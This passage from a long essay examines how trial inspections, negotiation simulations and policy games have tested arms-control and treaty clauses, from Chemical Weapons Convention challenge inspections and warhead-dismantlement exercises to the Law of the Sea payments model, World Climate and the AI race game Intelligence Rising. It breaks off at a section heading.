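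Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the results got past McNamara to President Johnson. Pauly's explanation to Harvard Political Review was that the agency that ran the games reported through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, while Johnson preferred to make decisions at informal Tuesday lunches with people he trusted. Ford thought the April 1964 game apparently had no effect on planning. He thought the same of the Johnson group's report, so the government's indifference wasn't limited to games.

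The organisers of Crimson Contagion finished their draft report in October 2019, three months before the first American case of Covid-19. Even a government that accepted every finding could hardly have rebuilt its mask stocks in that time, as they had been low since the 2009 influenza pandemic. The White House later cited a September 2019 order on influenza vaccines as a response, but better influenza vaccines were no help against a coronavirus.

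Treaty drafters face a similar deadline, because a clause is much harder to change once governments have signed. For the clarification game to affect the text, its organisers need to know before they start who can still change the rule, and by what date.

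## Exercises that tested inspection clauses

In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries spent three days in Washington working through a challenge inspection scenario. Governments had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention nine years earlier, so it was too late to redraft the inspection clause, and the experts looked only for ways to make it work as written. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) includes the scenario and a summary of the discussion.

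The workshop was a seminar discussion, so nobody had to play the accused government, but it was unusually concrete. A US Defense Department official had written a scenario with flight times, a map and completed treaty forms, and the group could draw on trial inspections held by Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

### A challenge inspection by the clock

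In the scenario, the United States suspects an invented country, Erehwon, of making chemical weapons at an industrial complex with about fifty buildings. At 7:45 on a Monday morning, it asks the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to inspect the complex. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member governments, then has twelve hours to stop the inspection.

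The Council needs 31 votes, a three-quarters majority, to stop the inspection, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If half the members stay away, the inspection goes ahead. On most other matters of substance, the Council needs a two-thirds majority to act, as Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

| Step | Limit in the convention | In the scenario |
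|---|---|---|
| The Council can stop the inspection | Within 12 hours of the request | It meets after five hours and lets the inspection proceed |
| The host learns which site it is | At least 12 hours before the inspectors land | 13 hours before |
| The inspectors reach the edge of the site | Within 36 hours of landing | After 33 hours |
| The host lets them in | Within 108 hours of landing | After 108 hours |
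| The inspection ends | 84 hours after it starts, unless both sides extend it | After 84 hours |

Although Erehwon meets every deadline, the inspectors don't get inside until nearly six days after the request, and for five of those days the host knows where they are going.

Erehwon causes much of the delay by using its rights under the convention. Four inspectors land on Tuesday evening and want to drive to the site to start watching its gates. Erehwon keeps them at the airport until the other 26 have arrived and its officials have examined the equipment. Workshop participants thought the examination could take four to six hours. The whole team then waits outside the fence for three more days, monitoring the gates.

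The wording of the clause encourages this. The host must give access "as soon as possible", but in any case within 108 hours. The US Defense Department regarded the full 108 hours as an absolute right, an interpretation Tucker calls controversial. Some hosts are likely to treat the outer limit in a similar clause as time they are entitled to use.

Once the inspectors are inside, the two sides must agree on managed access, the rules that let inspectors check compliance while the host protects unrelated secrets. Erehwon's officials explain that a research laboratory does confidential government work, so they open only five of its fifteen rooms, chosen at random. If only one room held the evidence, the inspectors would have a one-in-three chance of seeing it.

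Workshop participants thought random selection made sense for sites such as a row of identical storage bunkers, but probably not for this laboratory. Several preferred to let the inspectors walk through the building with every door open before choosing five rooms to examine closely. The host would reveal slightly more, but the inspectors could base their choice on what they had seen.

At the end of the scenario, the inspectors have taken a few samples and found none of the chemicals they were looking for, but some of their questions remain open. Erehwon's deputy foreign minister calls the request abusive and wants the United States to pay for the disruption. The participants expected real inspections to end similarly. They advised the requesting government to announce at the start that it wants to clarify a concern, because people who expect proof of a crime will take anything less as an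 acquittal.

### Faults from trials and faults from discussion

Some of the faults in Tucker's summary had already occurred in trials. The accusing government may send an observer. In one British trial, an energetic participant played this role with a list of things to find out, but the hosts confined the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and angrily accused them of concealing essential information. The workshop concluded that an observer needs enough access to vouch for the inspectors' work.

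In a trial in Brazil, some of the inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75 percent of what they heard. The convention requires a lengthy approval process before the OPCW can add outside linguists to a team, and an interpreter supplied by the host may not be neutral. The workshop suggested hiring translators to work remotely on faxed documents and audio files.

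In a trial at a commercial chemical plant, the inspection coincided with a shift change, and dozens of vehicles left at once, more than the inspectors could check. When British hosts were too helpful, inspectors suspected that they were being steered. Some of the least informative briefings came from American military sites. Reassuringly, the British trials also showed that hosts who prepared carefully could find some way to let inspectors into even the most sensitive building.

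Experts talking around a table could have predicted the language problem, but they would have been less likely to predict the press conference, which happened because one person had a mission and another group obstructed it.

The discussion identified faults that a trial at a single site would miss. Many of the governments' delegates to the Executive Council worked in Brussels and might not reach The Hague with instructions from home within twelve hours. An inspection goes ahead unless 31 members object, so their absence wouldn't hold up the inspectors, but it would hurt a country facing a malicious request, because its supporters might not be able to assemble in time.

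The participants also noticed that the OPCW had no separate budget for challenge inspections, so each one would use up money meant for routine visits. They worried about software that hides part of a chemical analysis to protect trade secrets. At its strictest setting, it reports only whether a sample contains one of the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the chemist can't tell whether the machine is working. The workshop recommended that inspectors offer to do the full analysis while the host watches. Either way, inspectors would have to choose samples carefully, because the OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse only five to seven on site.

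The scenario's author wrote in the problem of moving thirty inspectors with only ten free seats per flight, so the late arrival of most of the team is an assumption rather than a finding from the trials or the discussion. The problem reflected a real constraint, because the OPCW had no aircraft of its own and had found that buying or chartering them would cost too much. But the trials had used teams of only about ten people, so nobody had practised moving thirty. The workshop's advice to send a small advance party is sensible, but it is based only on discussion.

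### A clause that nobody has used

No government had requested a challenge inspection in the 28 years to July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). When governments were worried about chemical weapons in Syria, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, they asked the organisation for other kinds of mission, which it put together case by case.

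Some practical arrangements are also still missing. At the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not named an airport or other point of entry for inspectors. Inspectors are entitled to use their own radios, but 107 states had supplied no information about frequencies. About half had made no arrangement for clearing a special flight, and 49 had either offered inspectors visas for a year or less or not supplied proper information about visas. The limits of 36 and 108 hours start only when the inspectors land, so any delay over flights and visas adds to the total time.

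The OPCW still holds exercises. In May 2025, thirteen inspectors trained in Slovakia with live chemical agents, in scenarios that included challenge inspections. But inspectors normally have to leave after seven years, and the challenge inspection clause has gone unused for about four times that long. Since November 2024, the organisation has been able to rehire former inspectors, which it says has already helped.

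Even with better logistics, governments might not request inspections. The 2002 workshop mostly attributed the lack of requests to politics. A government that requests an inspection may have to reveal how it learned about the site, may face an inspection in return, and looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention without requesting an inspection there. The participants wanted one or two challenge inspections a year, so that a request would seem ordinary, but they couldn't think of an easy way to begin, and each year without a request makes the next one look more drastic.

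### What it takes to deter cheating

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 30 if it is caught. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 10 × (1 − *p*) − 30 × *p* on average. That is zero when *p* is 25 percent, so in this example the treaty deters cheating only if the chance of detection is higher than 25 percent.

Now suppose that when one government cheats, another requests an inspection half the time. Inspectors get access in time in 80 percent of those cases, and they then find evidence half the time. The chance of detection is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20 percent. Cheating is still worth 2 on average (8 minus 6), so the clause fails to deter it.

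| | Request made | Access in time | Evidence found | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Access always in time | 50% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| More requests | 70% | 80% | 50% | 28% |
| Better evidence | 50% | 80% | 70% | 28% |

Even if the OPCW removed every delay over visas, flights and perimeters, detection would only reach the break-even point. More requests or better evidence would raise detection more, because those figures have more room to rise. Trial inspections can't show how often governments would request an inspection, because every trial starts after a request has been made. Given the convention's record, assuming a 50 percent chance of a request looks generous.

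The detection rate needed to deter cheating also depends on the penalty. If the penalty for being caught were 50, a rate of 17 percent would be enough, and the clause in the starting case would deter cheating. The calculation helps in deciding what an exercise should test, but it doesn't estimate how well the convention works, because spies and routine inspections may also expose a cheat without a challenge inspection.

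### Forty real weapons and 32 fakes

The chance of finding evidence depends largely on what the host lets inspectors see. The United States measured this in 1967 in Field Test 34 (FT-34), an exercise about destroying nuclear weapons. It was part of a programme called Cloud Gap. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP*, two American agencies set up the programme in 1963 to find out whether possible disarmament measures were technically feasible.

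The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) describes a four-month test in which inspectors followed 40 real nuclear weapons and 32 fakes through four American plants. At the time, the United States was offering to move 60,000 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium to peaceful uses if the Soviet Union would move 40,000. Both would get the uranium by taking weapons apart, and each would want to check that the other was doing so. Nearly all the inspectors were serving American officers, so real secrets could be exposed without reaching a foreign government. Specialists watched the whole test and counted the secrets exposed.

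The inspectors worked at four levels of access. At the lowest, they could look at the weapons and the material that came out of them, and at the highest they could also study X-rays. The number of secret items exposed rose with each level, from 34 to 41, 60 and 112. The share of correct judgements about which weapons were real rose from 49 percent at the lowest level to 81 percent at the highest.

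The 49 percent accuracy is lower than the roughly 56 percent an inspector would have scored by calling every weapon real, since 40 of the 72 were. Full access more than tripled the number of secrets exposed and still left about one judgement in five wrong. Teams of four did hardly better than teams of two. If that holds for other inspections, a treaty gains more from an extra degree of access than from extra inspectors, who also add travel costs.

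The inspectors did worst in the laboratories, where they checked the uranium and plutonium. The plants' own staff ran these laboratories and secretly interfered with 187 of the 504 operations. The inspectors noticed seven of the 187, or 4 percent, mostly because equipment had broken down or the staff had made a mistake. A team of professional scientists, who repeated part of the work at the end, noticed none. The agency thought skilled analysts would probably catch anything more than a small overstatement of the uranium's quality. Even so, it recommended that inspectors have complete control of any laboratory they rely on.

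The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the plants, cooperated but doubted the exercise's value. In *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), a memo written soon after the fieldwork, the commission's staff explained that they had expected few surprises and had no reason to change their minds. They also pointed out that, for this proposal, it didn't matter whether the weapons were real, as long as each country handed over the promised amount of uranium and plutonium.

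That is a good objection to the part of the test with fake weapons, but it makes the laboratory results more important. If only the material counts, the treaty depends on measuring it properly, which the inspectors almost completely failed to do.

The agency and the commission agreed on one change of procedure, which was that any real inspection should take place in a single building the host had designed for the purpose. The plants' ordinary tools, handling equipment and shipping containers had revealed secrets about the weapons' design. The commission's staff already favoured this change, and the test made them more certain. The agency also wanted another full rehearsal before any foreign inspectors arrived, since FT-34 had shown that "all problems cannot be anticipated". The two governments never agreed on the transfer, so the findings didn't reach a treaty text.

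### Foreign inspectors and an imaginary bomb

FT-34 used only Americans, so there was no risk of a foreign inspector learning how a warhead works. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rules out such disclosure because it forbids states with nuclear weapons from helping others acquire them. In 2007, Norway and the United Kingdom began to study how a country without nuclear weapons could still check that another country had dismantled a warhead.

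*The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), by Norway and the United Kingdom, describes an exercise in which the two countries swapped roles. Norway played Torland, which had ten nuclear bombs left and had promised to dismantle them, and British experts played inspectors from Luvania, which had none. The mock bomb contained a radioactive cobalt source. VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation specialising in verification, observed the exercise.

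The inspectors made a familiarisation visit in December 2008, before the inspection itself in June 2009. During the visit, the two sides agreed broadly on what inspectors could do and what limits the host would set. In a challenge inspection, they would have to settle these matters at the site, within the time allowed for the inspection.

Torland's version of managed access was strict. The inspectors handed over their phones and watches, notionally changed into the host's clothes and walked through a metal detector. Guards escorted them past covered equipment and areas marked off-limits. They wrote on numbered notepads, which the host collected and read. The host also supplied all the instruments in the secure area, and its staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched.

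This raises the problem that arose in the laboratories during FT-34, that inspectors depended on equipment belonging to the people they were checking. The two countries addressed it with an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from a sealed container, shows only a green or a red light, and then deletes the measurement. Green means that the declared material is inside. Because the light is all that anyone sees, both sides have to trust the device, so British and Norwegian engineers designed it together. They built two prototypes, and both worked in the exercise.

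The exercise did not settle whether inspectors could trust the host's other instruments, because the players assumed that somebody had already checked them. It showed that searching the rooms for hidden radioactive material with hand-held detectors took a lot of time. The UK-Norway Initiative (2012) lists a third exercise in December 2010, this time in the United Kingdom, with the British as hosts and more attention to how safety and security rules affect an inspection.

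The United States and the United Kingdom also ran an exercise in which the players wrote the rules themselves. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how, in 2010 and 2011, Americans representing "Tachonia" and Britons representing "Avalonia" negotiated which equipment the inspectors could use, then the detailed procedure, and finally carried out the inspection under those terms. This format is useful for treaty design because negotiators have to work under the wording they chose.

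### An exercise that changed its procedures

The clearest example of an exercise changing a procedure is NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification), which France and Germany organised at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, in September 2019 and April 2022. People from eleven countries took part in the first exercise as inspectors, hosts or evaluators (Niemeyer, Geisel-Brinck et al., 2020).

The organisers wrote extremely detailed procedures for the 2019 exercise, partly to leave the two sides little to argue about, and tested drafts in tabletop exercises and dry runs. The independent evaluators who watched the inspection still recommended more flexibility. According to the *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise*, the organisers then added a one-page flow chart and a checklist showing who does what at each step. They also let the two team leaders reorder, add or omit steps if both agreed.

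In 2019, a member of the host team swept the walls and floor with a hand-held detector while an inspector gave directions. In 2022, a gamma-ray imaging camera replaced the detector. It was easier to use, left less room for human error and covered places that were hard to reach by hand. According to NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*, Steiner Hoibraten, who led NuDiVe's inspectors, thought the hands-on exercise had revealed difficulties, such as managing time, that desk work would not have.

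It is harder to say how much each change helped. The 2022 scenario assumed that inspectors had already visited several times, so the surveillance cameras and the radiation monitor at the door were already in place, and the exercise didn't test the slow process of installing them. Some participants had also played in 2019 and knew the building. To build some trust, the organisers let the two teams have lunch in the same place, at separate tables, although they still slept in different hotels. All of this probably made the inspection go more smoothly, regardless of the merits of the new checklist.

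NuDiVe's organisers could change any rule between exercises because their treaty is fictional, but the experts on the Chemical Weapons Convention could not freely change that treaty's rules.

### A thousand square kilometres, and an empty bunker

Governments settled the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but the treaty is not yet in force, and they still have to approve the detailed manual for inspectors. Lessons from an exercise can therefore still affect the rules that inspectors will follow.

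The treaty would let inspectors search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for signs of a nuclear explosion. The Vienna-based organisation preparing for these inspections held a large field exercise in 2008 at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. It used the lessons to plan new equipment, training and rehearsals, and tested the results in 2014 in a second exercise beside the Dead Sea in Jordan, which lasted about five weeks and used 15 of the 17 search techniques the treaty allows. The main difficulties in a search on that scale are logistics and deciding where to look first, which a tabletop exercise can hardly reproduce.

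Neither exercise could test the vote required before an inspection. Under the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council must approve an inspection, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention it goes ahead unless three quarters object. The detection calculation therefore also has to include the chance of approval. If the Council approved three requests in four, the 20 percent chance of detection in the starting case would drop to 15 percent.

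A 2023 experiment in Switzerland dealt with the opposite task of checking that a place contains no nuclear weapons. According to Open Nuclear Network's *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) simulated an inspection at a former air defence site near Menzingen, under an imaginary agreement to keep nuclear weapons away from bases with the means to deliver them. UNIDIR wrote a model inspection protocol, borrowing procedures from existing arms control agreements, and used commercial satellite images to help monitor the site.

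A clause of this kind avoids part of the conflict that FT-34 measured. If the bunker is empty, the host has no warhead design to hide from the inspectors, though it may still have other military secrets. Treaty drafters can therefore sometimes make inspection easier by changing what inspectors have to prove.

### Inspections on a screen

Field exercises take too much work to run the many times needed to compare two versions of a rule. FT-34 took about 43 person-years, and the organisers and participants of NuDiVe 2022 spent thousands of hours on a single five-day inspection.

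Digital games might make this possible. *Disarmament inspections in virtual reality* (Hebel, Kuhr and colleagues, 2022) describes a virtual version of the NuDiVe inspection. *Gameful Simulations for Exploring Nuclear Arms Control Treaty Verification* (McNeill, Borgo and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of game that researchers at King's College London worked on with Britain's nuclear weapons establishment. One simulates a nuclear weapons programme in detail, so that players can see how complicated it is to comply, even for a state that means to. The other is a simpler, turn-based game between the state and the inspectors, which lets researchers quickly try out many scenarios and strategies.

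McNeill and colleagues emphasise that players need a good interface to cope with so much information. A player who misses a violation may have been confused by the screen rather than by the treaty, so the results need to be interpreted with care. A digital inspection also includes only the obstacles that its programmers thought of, while a real site can produce others, such as a lost key or an angry observer. It therefore makes sense to hold a field exercise first and build the digital version from what went wrong.

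A turn-based game could also include the decision whether to request an inspection, which every trial inspection leaves out. If the game penalizes a player for requesting an inspection that finds nothing, researchers can vary the penalty and count the requests.

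## Negotiation simulations and the problem of ratification

Inspection exercises usually start with the inspectors' rights already settled, but in reality governments must first agree to those rights and then win over their own parliaments, ministries and companies. A negotiation simulation starts with a draft text that nobody has accepted. It can test whether governments would agree to a clause, ratify it (formally bind their states to it, often after a vote in parliament) and keep to it once it becomes a burden.

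### Delegations and their capitals

Each country in a typical simulation has a delegation of a few players. The delegations start from a draft treaty so that they spend their time revising the text rather than writing it from scratch. Secret instructions tell each delegation what to seek and which red lines it must not cross. A chair runs the meetings and suggests compromises. Home governments, played by the control team or by other players, can change the instructions during the talks and reject the resulting treaty.

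Home governments can rule out every deal their negotiators would accept. Suppose two delegations are negotiating how long a government may take to answer a request under the clarification rule. The requesting side's diplomats would accept any limit up to 20 days, and the host's diplomats any limit of 7 days or more, so they can settle on anything from 7 to 20 days. But the host's security ministry wants at least 14 days to check the answer, and the requesting side's parliament won't approve more than 10. Either demand alone would leave room for a deal, but no limit satisfies both. A simulation that left out the ministry and the parliament would have produced a treaty that at least one of the two states would refuse.

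### Two and a half hours without a treaty

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a policy organisation in Washington, tested a new simulation with American University students on 27 April 2026. Five teams played the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. They had to finish a fictional treaty on artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems, under which only humans could decide to use nuclear weapons (Erath, 2026, *Students Learn Valuable Diplomacy Lessons In Arms Control Simulation*).

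All five countries supported that principle. In the first session, the teams mostly read out their national positions. After consulting their capitals, they began to bargain, and the main dispute was about verification. The draft let each state choose from a list of ways to show it was complying. Some players liked this flexibility, while others thought it left too much room for cheating. The American team insisted on strict verification, and the Chinese team wanted to link the treaty to pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. Near the end, someone proposed requiring every state to accept several kinds of verification but letting it choose which ones. The proposal drew interest but not consensus, and after two and a half hours the treaty was still unfinished. Most players doubted that more time would have been enough.

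Several teams found their own home government the hardest party to negotiate with. The American delegation was told that Congress would expect robust verification, but that American industry would need protection from foreign inspection of its technology. These demands conflict, because a country that wants to inspect others usually has to let them inspect it. Several students thought they could have reached agreement fairly easily without their governments.

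This is weak evidence about what real governments would do. The Center designed the simulation to resemble negotiations that run into trouble over verification, so the students' trouble with it is unsurprising. The conflict with the capitals also came partly from the instructions. But the Center could easily test the students' view that the capitals prevented a deal. It could give the same draft to several new groups, half of them without home governments, and compare how many in each half reach agreement.

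Erath, who chaired the talks, reports that the players hadn't foreseen how much the chair would matter. He suggested several compromises that combined points from different delegations. A chair who knows the scenario can therefore influence the result much as an umpire can, so organisers who want to compare sessions should limit what the chair may propose.

### The Senate's two-thirds

Students in Matthew Bunn's course at Harvard had several days to negotiate under the rules in Harvard's *Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* (2019). The simulation is set in February 2021, four days before New START is due to expire. China, Russia and the United States have agreed to discuss a nuclear agreement among all three or between any two. The American team decides who won the 2020 election, and the Chinese team decides whether China will accept any limits.

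Foreign ministers negotiate, but each head of state makes the final decision. In the opening session, other team members may only whisper to their negotiator or pass notes. The teams need a framework that covers the limits, what counts towards them, verification, disputes and duration, but they don't have to write treaty language.

The rules include a reminder to all players that an American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, "a very difficult political hurdle". The teams can choose a treaty, an executive agreement (which the president can conclude without that vote), or something less formal. They can also extend New START for up to five years, which requires no new ratification under the treaty's terms. The real US and Russian governments extended it without a US Senate vote, although Russia's parliament did ratify the extension. However, a later president can usually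 drop an executive agreement more easily than a treaty.

But the game doesn't include a vote, so the players have to keep the Senate in mind without ever finding out whether they judged it correctly. Real governments do misjudge it. The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. That treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it. If each had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be only about 10 percent (0.95^44). States watch one another, so the real chances aren't independent, but a clause acceptable to nearly every state can still fail under such a rule.

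To test ratification, a designer could recruit nine people who took no part in the talks to play senators, give each a private brief, and require six of them to approve the text. The delegation would then have to explain its concessions to people who hadn't watched the other side make any. Another turn, set two years later, after an election, could test whether the new government keeps the agreement.

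Some simulations cover only the home side. In CFR Education's *Arms Control*, a classroom exercise, students play the US National Security Council and decide how to respond to a rival's anti-satellite weapons. They can seek a treaty, announce their own limits and hope the rival follows, or build more weapons and defences. Nobody plays the rival, so the exercise can show what one government might want but not whether the other would agree.

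### A computer model in a real negotiation

The best evidence of an effect on a real text comes from a computer model that diplomats used in the 1970s. The model worked out the consequences of each proposal, as a control team often does in a simulation, though it involved no role-play.

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea was negotiating rules for mining nodules, metal-rich lumps on the deep ocean floor beyond any country's waters. Mining companies, or contractors, would have to pay an international Authority that acted for all mankind. Developing countries generally wanted high payments, and industrial countries worried that these would deter investors. Nobody knew how much such a mine would earn because none had operated before.

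Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the group negotiating the payments, wrote a memo in May 1978 that is archived with the UN General Assembly's *Co-ordination of marine activities*. His financial experts couldn't continue without shared assumptions, so they adopted those of an MIT study. In that study, a mine cost about $560 million to develop and $100 million a year to run, and produced metal worth about $260 million a year. Koh subtracted the running costs and a tenth of the development costs from the metal's value, leaving net proceeds of $104 million a year.

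The delegations could now compare offers that had been hard to compare. For a mine with ordinary profits, the United States offered the Authority 60 percent of the proceeds that came from the seabed, while Norway offered 50 percent at first and 80 percent later. But the United States attributed only a fifth of a mine's net proceeds to the seabed, and Norway attributed half. The American 60 percent was therefore 12 percent of the total, and Norway's 50 percent was 25 percent of it. Koh's memo converted the proposals, which also included a charge on production, into dollars:

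| Proposal | Payments to the Authority over 20 years |
|---|---|
| India | $1,600 million |
| Norway | $1,050 million |
| United States | $355 million |
| Japan | $240 million |
| European Economic Community | $151 million |

A Norwegian delegate then used the model to revise Norway's offer. In a speech among the same papers, the delegate said the earlier offer would have paid the Authority $1,280 million over 25 years of production and earned the contractor about 14.5 percent a year after American taxes. The delegate tried larger payments at the start, including $5 million on signing, and smaller shares of the profit later. The Authority's total fell to $1,264 million and the contractor's return to about 13.8 percent. The Authority would have received some of its money sooner, but the contractor would have had to finance those payments for years before the mine earned anything.

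The delegate dropped that version and proposed one with no payment on signing. It would pay the Authority $981 million and earn the contractor 15.3 percent. Without the model, the delegations could have argued for weeks about the $5 million without knowing how it would affect either side's income.

The figures depended heavily on the assumptions. The MIT study assumed that nodules contained 2.8 percent metal, but several delegations pointed to newer studies that gave 2.4 percent. If sales fell in proportion, they would drop from $260 million to about $223 million a year, and net proceeds from $104 million to $67 million. A 14 percent error in the metal content would remove more than a third of the money the delegations were trying to divide. Koh acknowledged that reality might be very different.

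### Agreed in New York, refused in Washington

Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, write that the model helped bring about consensus. Nyhart had led the MIT team, so he had an interest in that conclusion. An official United Nations record of the conference supports part of their claim. Delegates widely accepted that revised proposals from Koh's group had improved the prospects for consensus, although they still disagreed about the Authority's level of revenue. The record doesn't show how much of this progress was due to the model and how much to a skilful chair.

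*The computer as mediator* (Sebenius, 1982) examines four negotiations in which analysts introduced models. Sebenius argues that if a model appears independent and credible, adversaries can cite it as their reason for changing position, without conceding to an opponent. This would help a diplomat who has to explain the change at home. He also warns that such models may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values clash.

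Delegates from 158 countries expected to finish the 320-article Law of the Sea treaty at a session in New York in March 1981. According to Multinational Monitor's *Law of the Sea* (1981), the State Department announced a week beforehand that the United States would not conclude the talks until it had reviewed the whole text. A few days later, Ronald Reagan's new administration fired its acting chief negotiator. The United States voted against the convention in 1982. Koh told Multinational Monitor (1982) that the administration's "pragmatic conservatives" had lost to ideological conservatives who distrusted the United Nations. Koh was a disappointed negotiator, but if he was right, better estimates of mining profits would probably not have changed the vote.

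The conflict eventually led to the final agreement of 1994, which replaced most of the convention's detailed payment terms with principles. Kikugawa (2009) follows the negotiation from the American rejection to this agreement. According to the International Seabed Authority's *DSM* (2017), one of the principles is that rates should be within the range of those for mining on land. President Bill Clinton sent the revised treaty to the Senate that year, but the Senate didn't vote on it in the next three decades. The model probably helped the conference agree on a clause, but no mine ever operated under that clause.

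The Authority has since returned to the same method. *Development of an Economic Model* (2022), by another MIT group, the Materials Systems Laboratory, compares ways of charging contractors. The International Seabed Authority (2022) also published a comparison of four financial models, for which analysts built a copy of each to find out why their results differed. Designers of simulations could use the same check, though it doesn't settle what a model should take into account. RNRF's *A Comprehensive Approach to the Payment Mechanism for Deep Seabed Mining* reports criticism that the talks have favoured a model that prioritises making mining possible over fair compensation for the lost resources. Governments were still negotiating the mining rules in 2026, according to Berman, Owley and Broad (2026), who argue that international law requires a moratorium until scientists know more about the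 environmental effects.

### What World Climate changes

World Climate combines a role-play with a computer model. Players form six delegations representing the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries and other developing countries. Each delegation decides how its emissions will change up to 2100, what it will do about forests, and how much it will give to or seek from a climate fund. The facilitator, playing a senior UN official, enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a simplified climate model that calculates the resulting warming in about a second. The delegations then negotiate again.

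Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, report that in their experience the first pledges always fall short of what is needed to limit warming to 2 °C. Many players are surprised that carbon dioxide in the air keeps rising after emissions start to fall. The facilitator compares the atmosphere to a bathtub, where the water rises as long as more flows in than drains away.

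The researchers surveyed participants before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. The share who understood the bathtub problem rose from 33 to 50 percent, and the share who knew that humans are the main cause of climate change rose from 74 to 85 percent. On scales from 0 to 1, the sense of urgency rose from 0.74 to 0.79 and the intention to act from 0.81 to 0.85. Increases in the intention to act tended to be larger among people whose sense of urgency grew more, but were not linked to gains in knowledge.

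These average gains are modest, but they are far better evidence than a few enthusiastic quotations. Only 42 percent of the 2,042 participants gave usable answers to both surveys. The study had no comparison group, so a good lecture might have taught as much, and filling in the first survey may itself have made people more attentive. The researchers also asked what people intended to do but didn't check whether they did it.

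The third of participants who began with the least sense of urgency gained the most, from 0.59 to 0.69, while the top third hardly changed. Rooney-Varga and colleagues attribute this to the top third's lack of room to improve. Part of the difference may be chance, because people who happen to score unusually low on one survey tend to score higher on the next, even if nothing happens in between. This effect can't explain the rise in the overall average.

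Policymakers have also used C-ROADS, but Rooney-Varga and colleagues don't examine whether it changed any agreement. The simulation also leaves out ratification. Once a pledge is entered, the model calculates the climate as if the country will keep it until 2100. In June 2017, while the researchers were still collecting surveys, the American president announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement.

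### Players who give way too easily

Critics can object that students and retired officials make concessions more easily than states do. A student who gives up a missile programme loses nothing and may want to finish quickly. A retired ambassador no longer answers to a minister and may have joined because they believe in agreements. If so, simulations will make difficult clauses look acceptable.

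There is little evidence for this objection. The American University students failed to agree even though they had expected it to be easy, and the two experienced groups in Green's nurses' pay dispute didn't settle either. The objection is still plausible, particularly for simulations that don't represent the negotiators' home governments.

Harvard's rules deal with part of the problem. Instructors grade students on thought and effort, whether or not they reach a deal. Before the talks, each team submits a memo on what it will ask for and offer, based on how well its country would do with no agreement, which gives the team a minimum to defend. Afterwards, each team publicly explains why its country joined an agreement or stayed out. However, players must assume that every party will support an agreement that meets its objectives, which leaves out governments that negotiate only to gain time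 or to please an ally.

Strict red lines, like those in the Center's simulation, make it harder for players to concede too easily, but they can also build a deadlock into the game. It is probably better to give the delegation some freedom and have somebody else play the capital, preferably a serving official from the ministry that would lose most from the clause. That official only needs to be available by telephone, which is easier to arrange than a whole day of play.

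Organisers can also measure how easily players gave way by comparing the final text with the minimum in each team's memo and counting the points on which the team accepted less. If a team went below its minimum on three points out of five and can't say what it gained in return, the organisers shouldn't treat its signature as evidence that a government would sign.

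## Games about AI races and AI emergencies

The students who negotiated over nuclear command systems had a draft treaty, but most games about AI begin before any agreement exists. Some simulate a race over several years between governments and companies to build more powerful systems. In others, officials sit in a cabinet room after something has gone wrong and say what they would advise.

### Intelligence Rising

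Intelligence Rising probably has the fullest published record of any AI race game. It grew out of the role-plays that Avin and colleagues described in 2020. As in the 2020 version, four teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, usually with two or three people each.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which each team makes two kinds of decision every turn. The team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, such as offering a treaty, poaching a rival's researchers or blockading a port. It also divides its AI research effort across a technology tree, a chart showing which possible advances depend on others.

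Each team has a budget and three kinds of power: soft, hard and cyber. These figures help determine whether a policy action works, and the result can then raise or lower them. In the 2020 version, teams rolled dice to advance along a technology tree. The designers later simplified the tree into two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. "Radically transformative AI", which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top.

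All teams commit to their decisions before learning what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves them all at once. A team can also keep its policy actions or research secret, and the facilitator resolves those in private. A company can therefore publicly promise to slow down while its researchers work on the next advance. In one game, the player for China put large resources into secret moves from the first turn. China had bad dice rolls in the first two rounds, but the investment kept producing benefits and eventually gave it a powerful advantage in cyber operations.

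Each team has its own conditions for victory, and it is possible for every team to lose. Some applications of AI bring "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce. Since a team has only two policy actions, dealing with a side effect may mean not acting against a rival that turn.

### What three facilitators saw in 43 games

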